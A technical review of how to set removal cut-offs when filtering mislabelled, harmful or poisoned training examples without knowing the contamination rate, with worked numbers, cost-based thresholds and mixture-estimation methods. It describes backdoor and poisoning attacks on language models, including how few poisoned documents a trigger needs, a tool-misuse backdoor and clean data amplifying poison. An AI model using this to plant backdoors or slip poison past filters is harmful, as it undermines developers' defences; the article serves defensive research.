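# Adaptive thresholds for removing outlier training examples when the contamination rate is unknown

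## Scores, cut-offs and the contamination rate

Score-based filtering removes bad examples from a training set before a machine-learning model trains on it. An example is bad if it has a wrong label, contains harmful content or was planted by an attacker (a poisoned example). All other examples are clean. A program gives each example a suspicion score, which is higher when the example looks more likely to be bad, and discards the examples that score above a cut-off.

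Choosing a cut-off is awkward because a sensible value depends on the contamination rate, the true fraction of the training set that is bad, usually written ε. Someone who scraped a million web pages or bought labels from a crowd-work site does not know ε. Many filters therefore require the user to supply an assumed rate, β, which may be wrong, or build one into a default setting. An adaptive cut-off is one that a method computes from the data.

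Much of the evidence comes from work on backdoor attacks, in which an attacker adds training examples that contain a trigger, such as one pixel of an odd colour, and carry a label the attacker chose. The trained model behaves normally until an input contains the trigger. Backdoors are useful for studying filters because the experimenters plant the bad examples themselves, so they can count how many a filter caught.

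### Where the scores come from

Training loss measures how far the model's prediction for an example is from its label. A mislabelled photograph tends to have a high loss, at least early in training, because the correctly labelled photographs train the model to predict a different label. Backdoor examples often have a low loss instead, because the trigger is so easy to learn that the model learns it first. Anti-Backdoor Learning, one of the defences compared in *Backdoor Secrets Unveiled* (Pal, Yao and colleagues, 2024), therefore treats a low training loss as suspicious. Backdoor Defense via Decoupling first trains the feature-extracting part of the network separately, and after that the poisoned examples have a high loss. So choosing a loss-based filter involves guessing what kind of bad example is present.

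Another family of scores uses a neural network's internal representation of each input, which is a long list of numbers. Examples that the network treats alike have similar representations. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, take all the examples that share a label, compute their average representation, and find the direction along which the representations vary most. An example's score is its squared distance from the average along that direction. This should work because training strongly favours amplifying the trigger, which alone predicts the label, and the amplified signal pushes the poisoned examples to one side.

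Other scores need only the classifier's output. STRIP blends an image with other images and measures how much the predictions vary. If the prediction stays the same whatever is mixed in, a trigger is probably causing it. Scaled prediction consistency multiplies an image's pixel values by factors from 2 to 12 and records how often the predicted class stays the same. Pal and colleagues report that brightening can wash out the trigger, so some poisoned images get low scores, while a clean image of a dark object can keep its shape at every factor and get a high one. When the scores of clean and bad examples overlap like this, every cut-off misclassifies some examples.

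### Ranking and cutting

A filter has to rank the examples well and then cut the ranking in the right place, and it can fail at either. Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) give an example of failed ranking in *SPECTRE*. They planted 125 poisoned images in one class of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes, and had two filters remove the same number of images, about 187. In two versions of the attack, the filter based on Tran and colleagues' score caught one poisoned image in one version and none in the other. SPECTRE, which first uses methods that tolerate outliers to estimate what the clean representations look like, caught all 125 both times. Removing somewhat more images would hardly have helped the first filter, because its score put almost every poisoned image below the top 187.

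Bad ranking can also do active harm. When Hayase and colleagues used a single-pixel trigger on 125 images, the attack worked on 63% of test images with no defence and on 83% after the older filter had run, because it had thrown out clean images and kept the poisoned ones. (That is one training run per setting, so the exact gap deserves some caution.)

Researchers usually summarise ranking quality by the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen bad example scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for a random one. The AUROC doesn't depend on a cut-off, so it is convenient for comparing scores but rather uninformative about how a filter will perform in use. Measuring that performance takes two other numbers. Recall is the share of bad examples that the filter removes, and the false-removal rate is the share of clean examples that it removes.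 Papers mostly call the latter the false positive rate, but Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, use "false positive rate" for the share of removed examples that are clean. When bad examples are rare, that share can be 80% while the false-removal rate is 4%.

Pal and colleagues report both AUROC and the two error rates for scaled prediction consistency, and their results show that similar AUROCs can come with different error rates at the same cut-off. They set the cut-off at 0.5 and used a simple patch trigger on 10% of the data. On Tiny ImageNet, the AUROC was 0.98 and the filter removed 7% of the clean images. On a 200-class subset of ImageNet, the AUROC was 0.97 but the filter removed 16% of the clean images, so a cut-off that works on one dataset may not work as well on another.

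The usual way around this is to remove as many examples as are thought to be bad. Perini, Bürkner and Klami (2023) explain in *Estimating the Contamination Factor's Distribution in Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* that this removes all the bad examples and no clean ones if every bad example ranks above every clean one and the assumed contamination rate equals the true rate. They add that the true rate is unknown in most real applications and that a wrong estimate makes detection worse.

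### Huber's contamination model and a worked example

The standard way to write the problem down goes back to the statistician Peter Huber in 1964. The data come from a mixture

(1 − ε)P + εQ,

so that each example is, with probability 1 − ε, a draw from the clean distribution P, and with probability ε a draw from some other distribution Q. Q is arbitrary. It may sit far away from P, overlap with it, or consist of a single point repeated many times. Huber took ε as known, which is the luxury that people filtering real training sets lack.

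Applied to suspicion scores, the model gives a small identity that is useful to keep in mind. For a cut-off t, let R(t) be the recall, the probability that a draw from Q scores above t, and let F(t) be the false-removal rate, the same probability for a draw from P. The removal fraction, the share of the whole training set that the filter discards, is then on average

εR(t) + (1 − ε)F(t).

The person running the filter can observe this total but none of the individual quantities on the right-hand side. A removal fraction of 5% might mean that the filter caught many bad examples or that it removed almost only clean ones.

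Some invented numbers make the difference concrete. Take a training set of 100,000 examples. Clean scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and bad scores a normal distribution with mean 3 and standard deviation 1. This is a good score by the standards of the field, with an AUROC of about 0.98 whatever the contamination rate. Now apply a fixed rule, "remove the top 5%", which always discards 5,000 examples. The expected results are roughly these:

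| Contamination rate | Where the cut falls | Bad examples removed | Clean examples removed | Bad share of what remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.65 | 91 of 100 | 4,910 | 0.01% |
| 1% | 1.73 | 900 of 1,000 | 4,100 | 0.1% |
| 10% | 3.03 | 4,890 of 10,000 | 110 | 5.4% |

At 0.1% contamination, the rule catches nearly every bad example, but about 98% of what it discards is clean. At 1%, it still discards more than four clean examples for each bad one. At 10%, it discards almost no clean examples, but its 5,000 removals leave more than half of the bad examples, over 5,000, in the training set. The score is the same in all three cases, and the user can't tell from the number of removals which row of the table applies to their data.

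Knowing ε would help a good deal but would not settle everything. At a contamination rate of 1%, an oracle cut-off (one set using the true rate, as a yardstick) that removes exactly 1,000 examples takes out about 630 bad ones and 370 clean ones. The other 370 bad examples remain because clean examples rank above them. Removing more examples would catch some of these but would also discard more clean ones, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is.

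### How existing defences set the cut-off

Pal and colleagues list twelve earlier backdoor defences, with the score each one uses and how it sets a cut-off. Five rely on a heuristic. Anti-Backdoor Learning isolates a set percentage of the examples with the lowest loss, while Backdoor Defense via Decoupling can treat the half of the data with the lowest loss as clean. The other three are scaled prediction consistency, a method that clusters the network's activations, and one that measures how far an image's representation moves under simple transformations such as rotation. That last method sets two cut-offs and leaves an uncertain set in between, which is reasonable when scores overlap, but the user then has to choose two numbers.

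STRIP and Cognitive Distillation estimate their cut-offs from examples known to be clean. Cognitive Distillation scores an image by how little of it the model needs to reach the same prediction. Spectral Signatures and SPECTRE remove a share of examples equal to 1.5 times an assumed contamination rate. Meta-Sift is designed to pick out clean examples, so a user who wants to find all the poisoned ones must set the cut-off by hand from the true poisoning rate. ASSET sets its cut-off automatically. SCAn has no score to cut, since it tests whether the representations in a class look like one population or a mixture. Both ASSET and SCAn need clean data.

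Pal and colleagues drew up the comparison to show the gap their own method fills, which cuts automatically at a fixed value of its score, and some of their classification is debatable. STRIP and Cognitive Distillation both get their cut-off from clean examples, but of the two, only STRIP is listed as needing a detection threshold from the user. Even so, each of the twelve methods needs verified clean data, a hand-set cut-off, or both.

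Tran and colleagues introduced the factor of 1.5 in 2018. Their algorithm takes an upper bound ε on the number of poisoned examples and removes the 1.5ε highest-scoring examples from every class. It is based on a lemma about the mixture model. If the squared distance between the average clean and the average poisoned representation is at least 6σ²/ε, where ε is now a fraction and σ² bounds the variance within each group, then some cut-off along the main direction of variation misclassifies less than a fraction ε of either group. With 10% contamination the averages have to be nearly 8σ apart to meet this condition, and with 1% more than 24σ. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and its constants are loose, but it shows why rare poison is harder to detect with this score, since a small group barely affects the direction in which the data vary most. The factor of 1.5 does not follow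 from the lemma, but the extra 0.5ε provides a margin for clean examples that rank above poisoned ones.

In the worked example at 1% contamination, that margin raises the number of examples removed from 1,000 to 1,500. The number of bad examples caught rises from about 630 to 720, and the number of clean examples removed roughly doubles, from 370 to 780.

The rule worked well in Tran and colleagues' experiments. For one trigger on CIFAR-10, 57 of 250 poisoned images survived the filter, but retraining still cut the attack success rate from 74% to 2%. In most other settings, few or no poisoned images survived. But when all the bad examples are in one class, the rule discards many clean ones. With 500 poisoned images and ten classes, following it literally removes 750 images per class, or 7,500 in total, at least 7,000 of them clean.

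SPECTRE kept the factor of 1.5 but limited the loss of clean data by first identifying the class under attack, then filtering only that class. Hayase and colleagues also tested how much the factor matters. Against three pixel attacks, removing more images than the number poisoned hardly changed the share of poisoned images caught. A nearly perfect ranking would produce this result, because the poisoned images would be at the top and further removals would take only clean ones. The result is weaker support for the rule when the score ranks less well, and it provides little evidence about the effect of underestimating the rate. SPECTRE also uses ε, the assumed contamination rate, in its estimate of the clean data, so a wrong value can distort the ranking as well as the cut-off.

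The rule then spread to models that read and write program code. Le and colleagues describe it as the usual setting there but call it impractical, because defenders are unlikely to know the poisoning rate. They tested 28 configurations against three kinds of trigger at poisoning rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. In six of the nine scenarios they found configurations that did better than the usual setting, and the best one in each lowered the attack success rate by an average of 42 percentage points. The largest drop, at 5% poisoning, was from 100% to 4%. The improvement can't all be attributed to the cut-off, because the configurations also differed in the model that supplied the representations and in how many directions of variation the score used. Le and colleagues also chose the best configurations after seeing the attack results, which a defender cannot do.

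Le and colleagues used fixed removal fractions of 10% and 15% instead of a multiple of the unknown contamination rate. Attack success averaged 78% after removing 10% and 67% after removing 15%, though removing less worked better in some scenarios. They chose 15% because it is about 1.5 times the highest poisoning rate they tested, so the fixed fraction still depends on an assumed rate.

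## What removing too much and too little costs

The best place to cut a ranking depends on how much each kind of mistake costs. Suppose every bad example left in the training set does damage a, and every clean example thrown away costs b. Keeping an example that is bad with probability p then costs pa on average, and removing it costs (1 − p)b. Removal is cheaper when pa is larger than (1 − p)b, which works out as

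p > b/(a + b).

If a bad example does ten times as much damage as the loss of a clean one (a = 10b), the threshold for removal is a 1/11, or about 9%, probability that the example is bad. Removing examples just above this threshold is the right decision even though about ten in eleven of them are clean.

### The best cut-off when everything is known

Getting from a score to p takes the contamination rate. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an example with score s is bad are the odds before anyone looked at the score, ε/(1 − ε), multiplied by how much more common that score is among bad examples than among clean ones. In the worked example from the previous section, clean scores centre on 0 and bad scores on 3, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the multiplier comes to e^(3s − 4.5). Setting the odds equal to b/a gives the best cut-off:

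t = 1.5 + (1/3) ln[(b/a) × (1 − ε)/ε].

With a = 10b, the threshold for removal is a score of about 2.26 at a contamination rate of 1% and about 3.04 at 0.1%. The threshold is higher at the lower rate because an example with a given score is less likely to be bad. At the 1% rate, an example with a score of 3, the centre of the bad group, has a 48% chance of being bad, well above the probability needed for removal. At 0.1% the chance is only 8%, so the rule keeps the example even though its score is typical of a bad one.

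For 100,000 examples the expected results are roughly these, with costs in units of b:

| Contamination rate | Best cut-off | Bad examples removed | Clean examples removed | Cost with no filter | Cost at the best cut-off | Cost of "remove the top 5%" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3.04 | 49 of 100 | 120 | 1,000 | 630 | 5,000 |
| 1% | 2.26 | 770 of 1,000 | 1,170 | 10,000 | 3,500 | 5,100 |
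| 10% | 1.46 | 9,380 of 10,000 | 6,430 | 100,000 | 12,700 | 51,200 |

At 0.1% contamination, removing a fixed 5% of examples does five times as much harm as removing none. At 10% contamination, it does much less harm than removing none, but still four times as much as the best cut-off.

The formula contains the cost ratio and the contamination rate only as a product. Misjudging either by a factor of ten moves the cut-off by about 0.77, so someone who knows ε exactly can still cut in the wrong place by misjudging how harmful a bad example is. The popular rule of removing 1.5 times the assumed number of bad examples relies on an unstated assumption about that harm. At 1% contamination and a = 10b, removing 1,500 examples costs about 3,600, close to the minimum, while removing exactly 1,000 costs about 4,100. If keeping a bad example and removing a good one are equally costly, removing 1,500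 costs about 1,060, slightly more than the 1,000 cost of removing nothing.

Mixture models can estimate p from the scores, under assumptions about the shape of the score distribution, but the scores contain no information about a and b. Researchers can learn about a and b by removing different amounts of data, training a model each time and measuring the results.

### Varying the removal fraction in fine-tuning data

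Fine-tuning, the further training that turns a language model into an assistant, can make a model more willing to answer harmful requests even when no training example looks harmful. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) looked for the examples that cause this in Tulu 3, a public collection of 939,343 fine-tuning examples. They scored each example using its gradient, which describes how training on that example would change the model. The score is high when this change resembles the one that known unsafe responses would cause. For comparison, they had a language model, the "LLM judge", grade every example from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe).

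They removed different fractions of the data by each score and fine-tuned a small Llama model three times per setting. They then attacked it by adding an optimised string of characters to harmful requests. The attack success rates, with standard errors, were:

| Removal fraction | LLM judge | Gradient score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 38.0% ± 1.5 | 38.0% ± 1.5 |
| 5% | 36.3% ± 1.9 | 35.0% ± 1.5 |
| 10% | 35.0% ± 1.5 | 33.7% ± 1.2 |
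| 20% | 39.0% ± 1.6 | 30.3% ± 0.3 |
| 40% | 43.0% ± 2.5 | 39.0% ± 0.6 |

Gradient filtering helped most when it removed 20% of the examples, and the gain disappeared entirely at 40%. The judge did best at 10%, though a three-point dip is small relative to the errors. Nobody tried a fraction between 20% and 40%, so the best fraction for the gradient score could differ considerably from 20%.

Reddy and colleagues take the turning point as a sign of how much safety-degrading data each method can find. That seems reasonable for comparing the two methods. But the turning point marks where removing a few more examples does as much harm as good, which also depends on how harmful each kind of error is, so it is not an estimate of the contamination rate. In the worked example at 1% contamination, the best cut-off removes 1.9% of the data if a = 10b and only 0.6% if a = b.

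Reddy and colleagues suggest that removing more data can make a model less safe because the judge starts to remove examples that support safety, and their breakdown of the removals fits this. At a removal fraction of 20%, the gradient filter discarded 39% of the WildJailbreak subset and 41% of the WildGuardMix subset, while the judge discarded 33% and 44%. Both subsets help teach a model how to respond to harmful requests, and one of the removed examples is a plain refusal. The judge reads the request as well as the answer, so it can give an example a low score because the request is harmful, even when the model correctly refused it.

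Some of the judge's removals may also have been random. It removed between 15.4% and 15.7% of the examples in each of seven quite different subsets, covering maths, code, tables and scientific text. Reddy and colleagues think this shows that the judge responds to surface content, but it could also result from how they broke ties. The judge gives whole-number grades, and they chose at random among examples tied at the cut-off. If most examples in these subsets had a grade of 0 and the cut-off fell among the zeros, each subset would lose about the same share by chance. In that case, the judge found fault with only about 5% of Tulu 3, and the rest of the 20% was removed at random. With a fixed removal fraction, a filter has to keep discarding examples even when its score no longer distinguishes between them.

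Filtering reduced ordinary ability only slightly. With the top 20% of examples by gradient score removed (almost 188,000), the small Llama model solved 32.6% of a set of school maths problems, compared with 33.4% with no filtering and 31.9% with a random 20% removed. These differences are within the noise, so losing the average Tulu 3 example seems to do little harm, at least for the skills these tests measure.

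The same removal fraction can be nearly enough for one dataset and far too little for another. *DataShield* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) scores examples by how far they shift a model towards complying with requests, and always removes the top 20%, a figure taken from earlier work. It describes the data with Huber's contamination model, but omits the mixing proportion ε and doesn't estimate it. Before fine-tuning, a Llama 3 model gave harmful answers to 12.75% of the requests in one test. Fine-tuning on 10,000 examples from Alpaca, a public instruction dataset, raised this to 23.75%; with filtering, it rose only to 14.25%. With Dolly, another such dataset, it rose to 79%, and filtering only reduced it to 60%.

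Poor ranking probably doesn't explain the Dolly result. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the 1,000 lowest-scoring Dolly examples, it gave harmful answers to 2% of the requests, compared with 37% for 1,000 random examples and 91% for the 1,000 highest-scoring ones. The score is therefore quite informative, and removing more than 20% would probably have helped. It is hard to tell from these runs how much more, because training on fewer examples also does less damage.

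### Filtering dangerous knowledge out of pretraining data

Developers also filter the much larger text collections used to pretrain language models, for instance to keep a model from learning about chemical or biological weapons. These filters use classifiers or word lists to score documents for harmful content rather than for how unusual they are, so the results don't carry over directly to outlier filters. But the researchers varied the cut-off and measured what they lost at each setting.

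In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) scored documents with a small classifier, removed those above a threshold and trained models from scratch on the rest. Each threshold gave a different trade-off between dangerous and useful knowledge. At a threshold of 0.939, accuracy on multiple-choice questions about weapons-related knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant drop on any test of useful abilities. Chen and colleagues report this drop of 2.9 percentage points as a 33% reduction because they count only accuracy above the 25% expected from guessing. Filtering too aggressively mainly reduced knowledge of ordinary chemistry and biology.

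Chen and colleagues also added documents from a larger pool to the filtered data, so that both models were trained on the same number. Their results therefore reflect the harm from losing particular content but not from having less data. Classifier accuracy alone would have been a poor basis for choosing a filter. A large prompted model was slightly more accurate than the small classifier on machine-written test documents, but when they added it as a second check, the combined filter slightly improved the trained model's performance on the weapons questions.

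In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) chose to remove too much rather than too little. Their stronger filter discarded every document containing at least two terms from a list of biology-related words, which removed 8.42% of documents in the main phase of pretraining and 9.36% in a final phase that used more specialised text. The collection held over 400 million documents, according to the summary in EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, so the filter discarded more than 30 million. In a weaker version, a trained classifier reviewed the flagged documents from the final phase, and the filter removed only 4.96% of that phase's documents. If the classifier was right, nearly half of what the word list removed in that phase was clean.

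Even so, O'Brien and colleagues observed no loss in unrelated abilities. They trained on as much text as before and replaced the removed documents with ones that the word list had flagged but the classifier had approved, which kept the share of scientific text about the same. Under the cost rule, replacing lost text with similar text lowers b, which justifies a lower cut-off.

Removing smaller pieces of text also preserves more useful knowledge. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to remove it without losing biology. They compared removing whole documents with removing individual tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads. They removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. For the same loss of medical knowledge, removing tokens preserved more knowledge of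 biology. A document can contain one medical paragraph and ten useful ones, and a document filter has to keep or discard them all.

Removing more data made Rathi and Radford's models worse at everything, but especially at medicine. They argue that large models can tolerate aggressive cut-offs because they still learn the wanted skills from the remaining data. In other words, they argue that b falls as models grow, but the largest model in that experiment had 521 million parameters, which is small by current standards. For their other experiments, they chose the cut-off that maximised the F1 score, a standard accuracy measure that penalises a missed medical token and a wrongly removed harmless one equally. This convention is convenient, but it ignores how much harm each kind of mistake does.

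Later statements from developers have been less favourable to filtering. In a 2026 post on X, Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards at Anthropic, wrote that removing only very specific information about chemical and biological weapons had relatively small effects on a model's abilities in those areas, and that broader filtering had mixed results. He thought doing better would probably have required removing a very broad set of biology and chemistry knowledge, which would have made the models much less useful for science. He also expected filtering to become less effective as models use tools to look things up. Anthropic preferred classifiers that try to block dangerous exchanges when people use the model.

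Wei gave no thresholds or measurements, so his account is hard to compare with the published experiments. One of the Deep Ignorance researchers replied by asking whether Anthropic had replaced the removed documents with related harmless ones, which had prevented most of the loss of benign knowledge in their own work. The accounts may not conflict much. A drop of 2.9 points on a multiple-choice test could well seem small to a company that wants to be sure its best model can't help someone build a weapon.

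Other companies also filter their pretraining data. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes OpenAI's documentation for a model with downloadable weights, which describes reusing GPT-4o's pretraining filters for hazardous content. A researcher interviewed for the article complained that such companies reveal very little about their pretraining. Without a published cut-off or removal fraction, outsiders can't tell whether a company has chosen to risk removing too much or too little.

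### The number of bad examples that remain

The cost rule adds the same amount, a, for every bad example left behind, but the harm from a backdoor attack isn't proportional to the number of poisoned examples. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

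Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned a Llama model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

This can overturn the answer that the cost rule gives. If 250 of 100 million documents are poisoned, scores are distributed as in the worked example, and a = 10b, the formula puts the cut-off at about 5.03. That removes around five of the 250 and leaves a working backdoor. To leave fewer than 100, a filter would need a cut-off of about 2.75, which would also discard some 300,000 clean documents. That is 2,000 clean documents for each poisoned one removed, but only 0.3% of the collection, and losing them may be worthwhile to prevent a backdoor.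 Most of the benefit comes from getting below the number of poisoned documents that the attack needs, so removing the first few achieves little.

At a fixed contamination rate, larger datasets are harder to clean if the number of bad examples left must stay below a set limit. Suppose 1% of the examples are bad and at most 100 of them can remain. With 100,000 examples, the filter needs a recall of 90% and loses about 4% of the clean data. With a million, it needs 99% and loses 25%, and with ten million, it needs 99.9% and loses more than half. A filter with 90% recall would look equally good in all three cases if it were judged by the share of remaining examples that are bad.

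The number of poisoned examples needed for a backdoor varies between attacks, so 250 is not a safety limit. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs with a backdoor that makes a model misuse its software tools. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a working backdoor, and success became common from about 1,000. At 750, the attack failed even when those examples made up 49% of the data. Near the boundary, the outcome depended on the random seed. Anthropic describes the backdoors in the 250-document experiments as simple and triggering low-stakes behaviour. Souly and colleagues did not test whether these backdoors survive the safety training that normally follows pretraining, but they found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a similar backdoor.

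Clean data can even make an attack stronger. In one experiment in *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), 5,000 poisoned examples had no visible effect on their own. When the researchers added 100,000 similar clean examples, the model gave the attacker's chosen behaviour in 72% of its answers to prompts containing the trigger. According to the researchers, nothing in the poisoned examples alone ties the behaviour to the trigger rather than to the task in general, and the clean examples provide the contrast. The attack still needed a minimum number of poisoned examples.

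In a variant with 30,000 examples, the effect peaked when 30% were poisoned and vanished when all were. So a filter that lowers the poisoned share doesn't necessarily weaken the attack, especially if someone adds clean examples afterwards. These results also suggest that the damage per bad example isn't fixed, since the same 5,000 examples were harmless in one training set and harmful in another.

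### The loss of rare but legitimate examples

Clean examples also vary in value. A correctly labelled photograph of an unusual dog breed can have as high a training loss as a mislabelled photograph of a common one, because the model has seen few others like it. A filter that removes examples with high loss may discard both, even though the rare photograph is probably more useful than the average clean one, since the model can learn little about that breed from the rest of the training set.

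This kind of loss is hard to see in the overall false-removal rate. Suppose 500 of the 99,000 clean examples in the worked example belong to an unusual group whose scores centre on 2 instead of 0. The cut-off of 2.26 then removes about 40% of that group and 1.2% of the other clean examples. The overall false-removal rate rises only from 1.2% to 1.4%, and average accuracy on a test set with the same proportions would hardly change.

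Removals in real datasets are uneven in a similar way. At an overall removal fraction of 20%, Reddy and colleagues' gradient filter discarded 36% of the examples in a category that pooled one small subset of Tulu 3 with several very small ones. It also discarded 54% of a group of hard-coded answers, and the LLM judge removed 87.5% of the same group. Nobody has checked these examples one by one, so some may have weakened the model's safety. But the tests of general ability mostly covered maths, code and factual knowledge, so they would not detect the loss of a small group of unusual conversations.

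Harmful-content classifiers are most likely to remove clean examples when they are close to the forbidden subject. This is why Chen and colleagues lost ordinary chemistry and biology first, and why Rathi and Radford used biology to measure collateral damage. Removing too much can also change how a model behaves. When Rathi and Radford trained models to refuse medical questions, the model whose data had been filtered by document refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones, while models whose data had been filtered by token distinguished between the two.

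The cost rule can allow for rare examples by giving them a larger b. If losing a clean example from some group does five times as much harm as losing an ordinary clean example, and keeping a bad example still does ten times as much, the threshold for removal in that group rises from 9% to 33%. The group may also have its own contamination rate, which changes p for any given score. Separate thresholds are possible only for groups that someone has already identified, such as the named subsets of Tulu 3.

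## What can be estimated without knowing the contamination rate

The formula for the best cut-off depends on the contamination rate ε. Under Huber's model, which assumes nothing about the bad examples, no amount of data is enough to estimate ε. Statisticians can still estimate other quantities, such as the average of the clean data, almost as well without ε as with it, but they can say much less about how accurate those estimates are.

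### One dataset, many contamination rates

Suppose that 10% of a long list of yes-or-no answers are yes. Cho, Luo and Gao point out in *Robust Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion* (2025) that at least two explanations fit. Every answer may be clean, with a 10% chance of being yes, or every clean answer may be no and all the yeses may be contamination. Both explanations lead to the same distribution of answers, so collecting more answers can't show which is correct.

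Knowing the clean distribution P exactly removes only part of the ambiguity. Take data from the mixture (1 − ε)P + εQ, and relabel some of the clean examples as bad, so that a share γ of the dataset changes sides. The mixture stays the same:

(1 − ε)P + εQ = (1 − ε − γ)P + (ε + γ)Q′, where Q′ = (εQ + γP)/(ε + γ).

Huber's model allows the bad examples to have any distribution, so data with 1% contamination also fit any higher rate, up to 100%. At a rate of 5%, for example, four fifths of the bad examples would have exactly the same score distribution as the clean ones.

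Relabelling in the other direction soon runs out, because it can't turn more examples from bad to clean than the bad distribution contains. So there is a smallest contamination rate that fits the data, here written ε₀. Patra and Sen (2012), in *Estimation of a Two-component Mixture Model with Applications to Multiple Testing*, work out how far it can fall below the true rate. If clean scores have density p and bad scores have density q, then

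ε₀ = ε × (1 − the lowest value of q(s)/p(s) over all scores s).

If 30% of the bad examples score just like clean ones, the ratio never drops below 0.3, and ε₀ is at most 70% of ε.

*Extending the Patra-Sen Approach to Estimating the Background Component* (2021) explains ε₀ geometrically. If we scale the clean density up from zero until it first touches the density of all the scores, the scaling factor is the largest share of the data that could be clean, and the rest is ε₀.

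### What irreducibility adds

Statisticians call the problem of estimating such a share mixture proportion estimation. *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection* (Blanchard, Lee and Scott, 2010) studies the version closest to data filtering, in which one sample is clean and a second, unlabelled sample may be contaminated. Its condition for recovering ε is that the bad distribution is irreducible with respect to the clean one. *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility* (2023) defines this to mean that no part of the bad distribution, however small, is a copy of the clean distribution. In that case the ratio q/p gets arbitrarily close to zero somewhere, and ε₀ equals ε. *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (2013) uses the same condition for training sets with wrong labels.

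The worked example from the earlier sections satisfies irreducibility. Its ratio of bad to clean density is e^(3s − 4.5), which approaches zero at very low scores. The lowest-scoring examples are in effect all clean, so they can be used to estimate how many clean examples there are at higher scores. If the bad scores had a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, the ratio would never fall below about 0.11, its value at a score of −1, and ε₀ would be only 89% of ε. This agrees with *Class Proportion Estimation with Application to Multiclass Anomaly Rejection* (2013), which notes that irreducibility holds for two normal distributions with different means when the clean one is at least as spread out as the bad one.

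Irreducibility is a demanding condition for suspicion scores. Bad examples often vary, and some can score like clean ones, as Pal and colleagues found for poisoned images whose trigger washed out. Nobody can check irreducibility from the contaminated data either, because it concerns only the bad examples.

The importance of hidden bad examples depends on how the estimate is used. Suppose the true rate is 1% and three in ten of the bad examples score like clean ones, so that ε₀ is 0.7%. Using 0.7% instead of 1% changes the probability that any given example is bad by about 0.3 percentage points, which hardly moves a cut-off set at 9%. The estimate is much more misleading about how many bad examples remain after filtering. In a dataset of 100,000, nearly all of the 300 hidden examples would remain, and Souly and colleagues needed only 250 bad examples to create a backdoor.

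### A lower bound on the contamination rate

Patra and Sen estimate ε₀ by testing trial rates γ. For each γ, they take the cumulative distribution of the observed scores (the share of scores at or below each value), subtract (1 − γ) times that of clean scores, and divide by γ. If γ is large enough, the remainder looks like a cumulative distribution, rising steadily from 0 to 1. If γ is too small, the calculation subtracts more clean examples than the data contain, and the remainder dips below zero or falls where it should rise. The estimate is the smallest γ whose remainder is close to a valid distribution. Rescaling the scores does not change the estimate as long as their order stays the same.

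The meaning of the estimate depends on the tolerance used to define "close". A tolerance of about 0.68 divided by the square root of the number of examples gives a lower bound on the contamination rate that is correct with at least about 95% probability in large samples, whatever the bad examples look like. In simulations with 1,000 and 5,000 observations, the bound was correct in 95% of runs on uncontaminated data and in 97% to 99% of runs with 1% to 10% contamination.

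When contamination is rare, the bound can be far below the true rate in relative terms. In the worked example, which has 100,000 training examples, a rough calculation gives a bound of about 9.5% when the true rate is 10% and about 0.6% when it is 1%. At a true rate of 0.1%, the bound would usually be zero, even though the dataset contains 100 bad examples.

There is no upper bound on the contamination rate ε without further assumptions, because some bad examples could score exactly like clean ones. Bayesian methods produce a range of plausible values for ε, but the top of that range comes from their assumptions about the shape of the score distribution. Even the lower bound requires the clean distribution, which in practice is estimated from a trusted set. Any legitimate group missing from that set then counts as contamination.

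### Comparing estimates at many assumed rates

Many tasks require an estimate of something other than the contamination rate ε. SPECTRE, for example, depends on an estimate of what the clean representations look like. It uses its assumed contamination rate β both to make this estimate and to decide how many examples to remove.

Robust estimators of this kind usually guarantee that if the true contamination rate ε is no higher than the assumed rate β, the estimate lies within f(β) of the truth, where f is a known increasing function. If ε is higher than β, the error can be arbitrarily large. Raising β therefore makes the guarantee more likely to apply but loosens the error bound.

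Jain, Orlitsky and Ravindrakumar (2022), in *Robust estimation algorithms don't need to know the corruption level*, get round the choice by running the estimator at many assumed rates and comparing the answers:

1. Start from the highest contamination rate the estimator can handle, which is always below one half, and divide repeatedly by a fixed factor such as 1.1. Stop when f(β) is too small to matter. This gives a grid of assumed rates.
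2. Run the estimator once at each rate, and draw a ball of radius f(β) around each estimate.
3. Find the smallest β for which its own ball and the balls of all larger rates have a point in common.
4. Return any such common point.

On a line, the balls are just intervals. Suppose f(β) = 2β and the estimates come out as follows:

| Assumed rate β | Estimate | Radius f(β) | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
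| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | −0.3 to 1.3 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | −0.1 to 0.7 |
| 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.2 | −0.05 to 0.35 |
| 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 to 1.0 |
| 0.025 | 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.95 to 1.05 |

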